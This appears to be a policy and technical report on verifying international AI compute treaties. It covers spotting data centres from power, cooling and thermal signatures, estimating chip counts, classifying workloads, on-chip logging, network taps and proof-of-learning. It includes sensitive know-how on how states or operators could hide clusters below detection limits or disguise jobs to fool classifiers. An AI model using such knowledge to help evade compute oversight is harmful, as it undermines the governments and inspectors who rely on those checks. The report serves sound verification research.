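A large data centre needs a substation to convert high-voltage grid power. In the United States, substations are usually open grey lots full of transformers and steel frames. In China and the Gulf they are often indoors, so an analyst may see only a plain building with cables coming out of it.

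The Federation's other case was Colossus 1, an older Memphis site with about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published a satellite image with one substation labelled 8 MW and a planned one labelled 150 MW. The study identified a third substation about the same size as the planned one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcements supported this. But the inference relied on the utility's label for a similar substation nearby, and size alone would have been much weaker evidence.

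Rows of diesel generators provide backup power. American operators need air-quality permits for them, and the permits often state the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full load.

Some sites also generate most of their own power. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, although the company had permits for only 15. It began removing the extras after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outside observers had detected a breach of a declared limit, as they would need to under a treaty, but they already knew where the site was and could fly over it freely.

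Electricity meters measure the load directly. An office uses much less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. A foreign analyst needs the utility's records to see this, and can get them through cooperation or, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out, through espionage. The records may be incomplete where a site has its own power plant. Colossus 2, for example, gets much of its electricity from turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

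### Cooling, heat and water

Cooling equipment is the most informative trace because it usually stands outdoors and its capacity limits how much power the chips can use for long. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, which analysts can count only in images with a resolution of about 30 cm or finer.

The heat itself should be visible to an infrared camera. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a 10 MW AI site an area of about 2,000 square metres, so it would emit about 5,000 watts per square metre, compared with 400 for Habib's centrifuge plant. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for this reason.

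Public tests of thermal imaging from orbit are lacking. The Federation leaves the method for future research but mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, whose pixels each cover a 3.5-metre square of ground. A building of 2,000 square metres would fill about 160 pixels, and a shipping container two or three. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish when a known site started running, but a drone has to fly close to the site.

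Water use depends on the type of cooling. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a cooling tower that removed 10 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would use about 360,000 litres a day. That is 2% of what TSMC expected its first Arizona fab to need. Inspectors might see this use in a water permit or utility bill. Air-cooled chillers use hardly any water, so low consumption doesn't rule out a data centre.

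Water vapour can also show that a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where analysts saw vapour above one building's cooling towers. They also looked for coloured fringes on the fans, which appear when the blades are turning because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. At another building, they took the fringes and the cars parked outside as signs that it had opened.

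### Purchases of equipment

Customs and financial records can reveal a data centre before anyone photographs it. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a country that imports many more AI chips than its declared sites could use. Banks could also report unusually large payments to chipmakers. These records are less useful where a country makes its own chips, and they show that equipment exists but not where it is.

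More is known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the sites of only about 15%. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it isn't a very useful one, since a million chips in one place would need about as much power as Colossus 2.

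### From 121 chillers to a number of chips

Colossus 2 is a good example of how analysts estimate a chip count from an image, because the company later published the actual count.

1. *Count the cooling units.* An image from 8 September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers.
2. *Estimate the heat they can remove.* Epoch AI uses a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts the capacity of a unit from visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit.
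3. *Convert heat into IT power.* The cooling also has to deal with heat from lights and power supplies, so Epoch AI divides by an allowance for these. For the 121 chillers, it concluded that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each.
4. *Divide by the power each chip needs.* A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW. Then

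number of chips = 200,000 kW / 1.45 kW ≈ 138,000.

The company's stock-market filing gave about 110,000 processors for the first cluster, so a count that assumed H100s would have been 25% too high. The same assumption would have given only half of the 278,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the cluster's computing capacity, because the processors were a newer Nvidia type that draws about 2.2 kW with the same overheads and does the work of two and a half H100s. With the right chip type, the same 200 MW would have implied about 92,000 chips and 230,000 H100-equivalents, which is 17% too low. Part of that error may come from chillers that arrived after the September image.

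Each step adds its own uncertainty:

| Step | Error |
|---|---|
| Counting units | Small in a sharp image, but large if the analyst mistakes one type of cooling for another |
| Units to heat removed | Up to a factor of two either way, according to product specifications |
| Heat to IT power | At most about 20% for the biggest cloud companies and 40% for others |
| IT power to H100-equivalents | A factor of two or more if the chip type is wrong |

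No image shows which chips are inside. Epoch AI infers the type from commercial records of what the owner has bought, which a secretive government wouldn't publish. The type greatly affects how much computing capacity a site gets from its power. At Horinger, 170 MW supports about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips, or 2.1 kW for each. Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents at 946 MW, or 0.85 kW for each.

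Cooling equipment also indicates a site's capacity rather than its actual use. Sites in the database typically consume an average of 60 to 80% of capacity.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against sites where it had better information. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity of only one other site, and the model was nearly exact there too. Where Epoch AI had a less direct figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure.

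A further analysis suggested that an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that Epoch AI puts at 100 MW would then probably have between 71 and 140 MW. These results may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it partly to fit the same reference data, and its largest errors were bigger before that. Estimates for an unfamiliar design could be less accurate. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error.

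The Federation's study provides a looser check, reporting that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now gives 340 MW of IT power. Two case studies can't establish an error rate, and the study doesn't give one. It recommends treating satellite images as one source among several.

Epoch AI's sample is larger. Its database launched in November 2025 with just over a dozen American sites, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest version has 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

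The 46% figure is not the chance of detecting a data centre. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, so many of the missing sites are ones it hasn't looked for. The sites it did include were mostly easy to find, because its analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news report or someone else's database. For example, after reading in the New York Times about a group of Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

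According to the Federation's study, ordinary satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres without a tip, because even very large ones may look too generic to recognise.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten provide the most specific published estimate of a detection limit. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect AI sites above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that. The reason is mostly the cooling:

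| Site | Cooling visible outside | Where the same equipment is common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Ground-mounted cooling towers or large chiller plants | Much larger buildings |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings of all kinds |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would therefore attract attention. The cooling equipment of a 0.1 MW data centre would not, because 43% of all American commercial buildings have the same kind of packaged air conditioning.

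The 10 MW figure also has some experimental support. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that level (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four misses are not much evidence, because a program that detects half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more determined researchers might find smaller sites.

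Epoch AI is more cautious about its own coverage and says it could miss many sites below 100 MW. The two figures are compatible, because a trained program may recognise a 10 MW site if given an image of it, while a small team that relies on news reports may never look there.

How easily a data centre can be recognised from outside depends on its cooling design as well as its size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers at large sites are hard to hide. This is generally true, but Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

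Small AI clusters may also share a building with offices, a university or an ordinary data centre, so the building's power and cooling don't serve only the cluster. Scher and Thiergart note that methods for spotting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures.

Koopmanschap and Barten say only that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out" if a state is actively hiding them, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Neither they nor the other studies give the probability of detecting a deliberately hidden site of any size. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list satellite images and open-source information as a less robust supplement to their six main layers of verification. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

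A limit in megawatts also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a reasonable round number. At the rates above, 10 MW of IT power would run about 6,900 actual H100s, 4,800 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips at Horinger, or 11,800 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the largest site that could escape notice would hold about ten times as much computing capacity as it could today.

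The limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far below anything a satellite could detect. Sixteen H100s draw about 23 kW.

### False alarms

A method that finds every AI site is of little use if it also flags thousands of other buildings. Many businesses use a steady amount of power day and night, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip fabs and refrigerated warehouses. Analysts can often recognise a smelter or a paper mill from above, but two kinds of site are harder to identify.

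Ordinary cloud data centres, which store files and run websites, have the same substations and backup generators as AI sites. AI chips give off more heat in the same space, so heavier cooling is a clue. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI and the third did not. This is a sensible inference, but only about what the buildings could support. Ownership can be just as unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia whose chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

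Cryptocurrency mines are also buildings full of chips that run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, well above the level at which satellites can supposedly detect AI sites, and the largest reach 500 MW. Such mines are hard to distinguish from AI clusters by their metered electricity use.

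Power use alone is an even weaker guide to the kind of computing being done. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can produce demand similar to that of AI training, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption. Ansari's example of training with a distinctive power profile is BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day. That is an average of 150 kW, which is similar to the power use of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

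Many more sites resemble an AI data centre when the power limit is lower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses many private and Chinese sites. The same source puts the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, not counting any other kind of business.

If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, it would produce 20 false alarms among 2,000 sites with a steady load above 10 MW. Inspectors could visit all 20 in a year, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would normally allow 20 inspections of suspected sites per country per year. Among a million customers drawing about 100 kW, the same error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take 500 years to inspect at that rate.

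## Telling what a chip is computing

Inspectors who have found a data centre, counted its chips and matched each one to a register still don't know what the chips are doing. An H100 looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model, running a permitted one or simulating the weather. Even two training runs can be hard to tell apart. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a model meant for social benefit and one meant for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

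A nuclear inspector can learn much more about purpose from uranium's enrichment than a chip inspector can from a count of FLOP. Uranium enriched to 90% has few plausible uses other than weapons, naval reactors and a few research reactors, so one particle with a high reading is enough to start an investigation. A total of 10^24 FLOP could be a training run at the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, or a chatbot with 100 billion weights writing five trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for paying customers. The comparison between chips and uranium is weakest on this point. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material.

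### Rules for general-purpose chips

Some critics think chip controls are hopeless because chips are general-purpose. Ansari considers Mueller's argument the strongest sceptical position. Mueller argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so states would need total control over networked computers of every kind to govern it.

The usual reply is that rules can be limited to large clusters. Shavit would exempt consumer chips, on the grounds that policing people's own computers would be unacceptable. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on companies that rent out computing power, adds that very few customers rent clusters big enough for the largest training runs, so a provider can ignore the vast majority of jobs.

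This reply is convincing when the threshold is high. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and few organisations have that many. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 320 H100s for the same period. Many companies and some universities have clusters of that size, so inspectors enforcing the draft treaty would have to look into a lot of ordinary research.

Scientific work tends to use chips differently from AI training. Weather and physics simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, whereas AI training can use 16 bits or fewer, and an H100 is roughly 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. A record of which circuits were busy would therefore distinguish simulations from AI training in most cases. But forecasters now also train neural networks to predict the weather, and the record would not distinguish those runs from other AI training. Shavit found no straightforward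 way for a chip's built-in software to tell AI training from other work, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from his scheme until somebody found one.

### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

When a model writes a token, the chips perform about two arithmetic operations for each weight. Training includes the same calculation, followed by a second one that works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. The chips also have to store those changes and a running history of earlier ones. Typical figures for a model with 70 billion weights are:

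| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | About 6 per weight | About 2 per weight |
| Memory | About 1,120 GB, or 14 H100s | About 140 GB, or 2 H100s, plus space for each conversation |
| Traffic between chips | All the chips exchange changes several times a minute | Mostly within small groups, each running its own copy |
| Traffic with the outside | Very little | Constant requests and replies |

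Training loads a chip in a regular pattern, while the load from inference rises and falls with demand. The chip's arithmetic circuits are also usually less busy during inference. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch every weight from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic unless the chip serves hundreds of users at once. Reading a long prompt is an exception. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the arithmetic circuits about as busy as in training.

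Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training a model and running it, because it involves both. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, many times. A program grades the attempts, and a training step then makes the successful ones more likely. Developers commonly do this after the main training on text, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason this way.

Writing the attempts is inference, and it usually takes up most of the chips' time. Per token, it needs only a third as much arithmetic as the training step. But if the chips reach 5% of their top speed while writing and 40% during the training step, writing takes nearly three quarters of the total time, and more if the developer discards some attempts.

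To an inspector, the chips that generate a model's attempts during training would look much like a chatbot service, except that the text goes to a grading program instead of to customers and new weights keep arriving. A model in ordinary service keeps the same weights for weeks, so evidence about the weights would help more than readings of power or memory use. The drafters of an agreement would also have to decide whether generating these attempts counts towards a limit on training. Ansari expects the boundary between training and inference to become less reliable and finds that nobody has yet worked out a full set of rules for inference.

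### Guessing the job from power and memory readings

Workload classification infers what kind of job a cluster is running from readings such as power, memory use and network traffic, without looking at the code. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports, based on six interviews with cloud providers, that they already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance. It predicts that the largest training runs will stand out because they use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, exchange data between chips in regular patterns and produce little internet traffic.

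The best-known accuracy figure for identifying a chip's workload, 95%, comes from experiments on a cluster at MIT. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 jobs that trained ten types of neural network in 26 variants. The chips were Nvidia V100s, two generations older than the H100. Seven sensors on each chip tracked measures such as power, temperature and memory use.

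Their best program identified the network correctly 93% of the time from one minute of readings taken in the middle of a job. Most of the programs did worse on the first minute, possibly because loading the data looks much the same whatever the network. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) then reported slightly above 95% by dividing each full recording into windows and using the average or the spread of the readings in each.

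The 95% measures how well a program can identify which of several known networks is being trained. All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the experiments didn't test whether a program could distinguish training from inference, or AI from a weather simulation. Ansari overstates the result by presenting it as accuracy in identifying AI training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* also cautions that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more standardised software and data than a real cloud would have. It adds that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The test may also have been too easy, because Weiss and colleagues apparently divided their 19,481 recordings, one for each chip in each job, at random between training and testing. Chips working on the same job behave alike, so the program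 was probably tested on near-copies of recordings it was trained on.

On the other hand, a huge training run may be easier to tell from running a chatbot than one small network is from another, so the 95% figure could be too low for inspectors' purposes instead of too high.

All these experiments took place under cooperative conditions. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested classification against deliberate disguise. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that customers could alter their jobs to confuse a classifier, though this would probably slow the jobs down. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify jobs from readings such as power if the operator were a well-resourced state. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code to record known jobs on the same machines for comparison.

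### A balance sheet for chip-hours

Inspectors have an easier task if the operator first declares what the chips have been doing. Under the approach Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and inspectors check the entries. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This applies the material balance method from nuclear accounting to chip-hours instead of kilograms of nuclear material.

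A data centre with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 40% of those hours, so even rough accounts of how the hours were used could rule it out. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.4%. To rule that out, the accounts would have to be more precise than those of a plutonium reprocessing plant, where the IAEA expects an error of 1%.

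Inspectors can't tell how much computing was done from hours alone, because chips can work efficiently or inefficiently. Baker and colleagues propose estimating how efficiently each declared job should run, then comparing the total with readings from power meters and other sensors. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, so a meter can help confirm that chips were idle when the operator says they were. But power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so inspectors would need to calibrate the readings for each type of chip.

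The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it relies on the developers' own figures for training compute. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK and found no independent technical means of verifying reported training compute in any of them.

Proposals for checking declarations collect evidence inside the chip, from the network cables or by repeating part of the declared work.

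### Counters and logs on the chip

The simplest evidence from inside the chip would be readings from its activity counters. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and data sent to other chips. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the cheapest option but also the weakest against a determined cheat. The totals reveal almost nothing about the developer's model, which solves the secrecy problem, but they also don't show whether the chips did one large training run, ten small ones or a month of inference.

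Ansari also reviews two designs for more secure meters. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each circuit counts down an allowance of computation, and part of the chip stops working when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand such circuits, with about 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

The other design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the chip, where it monitors the data going in and out. One case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to Ansari, nobody has yet built either design or tested it against physical attack.

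Shavit's scheme records what a chip is working on. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses the job and copies the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage. Shavit's example has one copy per chip every ten days on average.
2. The software computes a hash of the copy and keeps it on the chip. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if any part of the copy changes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the copy.
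3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to account for the training run that produced it, with a record of the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.

Weights are recorded at random times so that the operator can't prepare. Each chip holds only one piece of a large model, but that piece consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same ones. The same method could record the weights of a model in service, which would help inspectors tell whether chips are running a chatbot or doing reinforcement learning.

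Inspectors would see only hashes at the third step. The main running cost to the operator is delay, because when one chip pauses, the others working on the same model may have to wait for it. For the inspectors, the cost depends on the size of the run they want to catch. With ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip checks a year and 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. By the same formula, catching runs of 10^24 FLOP among today's 22 million H100-equivalents would take about 1.7 million checks and 1,700 inspectors. (The formula covers runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a copy made before a run passes the limit proves nothing.)

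As with chip identifiers, rival states would have to trust the manufacturer, which writes and approves the built-in software. That software also has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies from one training program to another.

The H100 already has a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which code runs hidden even from the chip's owner. The chip can sign a statement about that code. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model. Ansari considers the technology suitable for small tasks on single chips but not yet for a training run across a whole cluster.

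Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what AI chips are doing. They also warn that states might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose putting taps between the chips so that inspectors could check whether the traffic matched the declared work. Inspectors could add some types of tap to existing clusters without replacing the chips, but the strongest types would need redesigned equipment around them.

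Cankaya and colleagues instead tap the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Their device computes hashes of all data entering and leaving, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors can ask the operator to send the data behind any hash to a separate, secure cluster. The cluster repeats the declared work and checks that the same inputs give the same outputs. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

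Rival states are unlikely to agree on a processor that both trust, so the design does not rely on one. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two paths, give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator can then confirm that they receive only hashes. The inspectors can monitor the operator's parts of the device in the same way. A chipmaker's certificates do not give either side this kind of assurance.

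A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. Operators would have to store their traffic for as long as the agreement required, but Cankaya and colleagues expect this storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs. Replies to customers would arrive perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds later, because the device holds data briefly before releasing it.

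The device doesn't exist yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built related equipment that works at the higher speed, so this gap looks like an engineering problem. Permitted outputs could still carry some hidden information, which is a more basic difficulty, and Cankaya and colleagues make it the priority for further work. The scheme also depends on physical monitoring of the building to make sure that no other connection exists.

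Even a perfect device at the edge of the cluster would only stop undeclared results from leaving. It wouldn't directly stop undeclared computation inside, which matters if the treaty bans the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues are therefore working on additional taps inside the cluster.

A cruder approach is to restrict the traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside, which could carry text but not the data that chips exchange in training. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, the group would send out roughly one megabyte of text a second. At that rate, exchanging one set of weight updates for a 70-billion-weight model would take about a day and a half, instead of seconds. Inspectors would need physical access, but they wouldn't have to see any code.

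This restriction would suit a high threshold better than a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. Ansari also reports rapid progress in training methods that need much less communication between chips, which could weaken the restriction even for large runs.

### Re-running part of a declared computation

Repeating a calculation is the most direct way to check it, but Shavit explains that inspectors can't repeat a whole training run. Doing so would take as much computation as the original, the developer wouldn't want to hand over the data and weights, and the result probably wouldn't match exactly.

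Checking random segments greatly reduces the computation needed to verify a training run. The idea comes from a 2021 proposal called proof-of-learning, by Jia and colleagues. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks a segment at random. A trusted cluster loads the weights from the start of the segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

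The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If 5% of the segments in a record were false, inspectors who checked 45 segments at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one false one. If the run were divided into 1,000 segments, they would have to repeat 4.5% of the work. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, 100 H100s could repeat that share in about two weeks.

A verified record would give inspectors more information than any meter. According to Shavit, it would show the total computation, the type of data, the share of reinforcement learning and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. Inspectors could therefore enforce rules about size and about what a model learns, such as a ban on certain training data.

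Computations are difficult to repeat exactly because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the order can vary from one run to the next. Inspectors would therefore have to accept small differences, which makes it harder to recognise a false record. This problem has shrunk since 2023, at least for inference. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical results on the same hardware with the same settings. They also cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 for repeatable results at large scale, supposedly with little loss of speed.

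Secrecy is a harder problem, because whoever repeats a segment needs the weights and the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically guard, and they list building them as work still to be done. The small size should help, since 100 chips fit in one room and two governments could each post guards at the door.

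Ansari lists proof-of-training methods among those that still need research and development. Existing versions rely on tests that seem to catch false records, but there is no mathematical proof that they always will.

### When the checks could be ready

In April 2026, Ansari published a taxonomy of 20 hardware-based mechanisms for governing AI and graded how close each was to use. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections and, if the operator cooperates, workload classification are available now. On-chip metering, proof of training and the guarantee processor need more research and development. Ansari's main finding is that the checks treaties most need are the least mature.

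Domestic regulators can rely on cloud companies to report on their customers, but under a treaty the operator may be the government being inspected. Physical inspection is an important exception to the finding, because Ansari rates it both essential to a treaty and ready for use. The grades are one researcher's reading of published work and did not involve a survey of engineers, and governments or chipmakers may have made more progress in secret.

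Ansari takes a timetable for on-chip mechanisms from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security. Development would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

By then, it may be harder to make manufacturers adopt them. Ansari thinks chipmaking could stay concentrated in a few companies until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. These dates are rough, but they fit the evidence on China's progress with lithography. Devices that inspectors can add to existing chips, such as network taps and external sensors, would shorten the wait, which is a good reason to develop them first.

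An agreement signed in the next few years would have to rely more on access. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology by visiting data centres and seeing more of what happens there. Governments would have to accept a greater risk to their secrets. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip and the external checks until there is substantial progress on the remaining technical problems.

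### Declared chips only

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat searching for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking that all the work done in known ones is accounted for.

Shavit states the same limit for his scheme. It can show that no forbidden training took place on chips that an operator lets inspectors monitor, but it does not cover exempt chips, consumer chips or older AI chips without the necessary security features. He notes that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs his system could reliably detect.

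## The smallest training run that could be detected

The largest training run an operator can keep secret depends on how many chips it can hide, how fast they work and how long they run. Satellites can reliably find sites of roughly 10 MW or more. In about three months, the H100s at a 10 MW site could do as much computation as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### From chips to FLOP

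The basic formula is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, and 40% is a common assumption for large training runs. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The table below divides each total by that number to get the number of chips, and allows 1.45 kW per chip for the computing equipment, not counting cooling.

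| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 46 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.46 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 46 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 460 MW |

Total enrichment work is calculated in a similar way, by multiplying the number of centrifuges, the SWU each one does in a year and the number of years. Centrifuges normally run at full speed around the clock, so utilisation matters less than it does for chips, where it is the least certain term in the formula.

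Analysts can also calculate the total from the model itself. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, so

total FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Marin, a project that publishes its code and training logs, provides a recent example. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion weights, of which only 23 billion are used to process any one token. Only those 23 billion count in the formula, so training on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Open Athena announced the start on 2 September and expected the main training to finish 90 days later, on 1 December.

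An inspector could compare the results of the two formulas. If a developer declared a model of Marin's size but kept 3,000 H100s busy for those 90 days, nearly three quarters of the computation would be unexplained.

The next table converts the totals for some well-known models into 90-day runs on H100s, though the developers may have used other chips. DeepSeek and Meta published the figures for their own models, while those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

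| Model | Training FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B (2026) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.2 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,800 | 9.8 MW |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12,200 | 18 MW |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,200 | 31 MW |

The original GPT-4 run took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. It used older, less energy-efficient chips. Lee estimates that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs every month. At that rate, the site would pass 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half. Low thresholds are therefore hard to police at big declared sites as well as at small hidden ones.

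### Two uses for 200 kW

Habib's small centrifuge plant draws about 200 kW and makes roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. The same power would run about 140 H100s, which would do about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. Neither site would stand out from ordinary commercial buildings.

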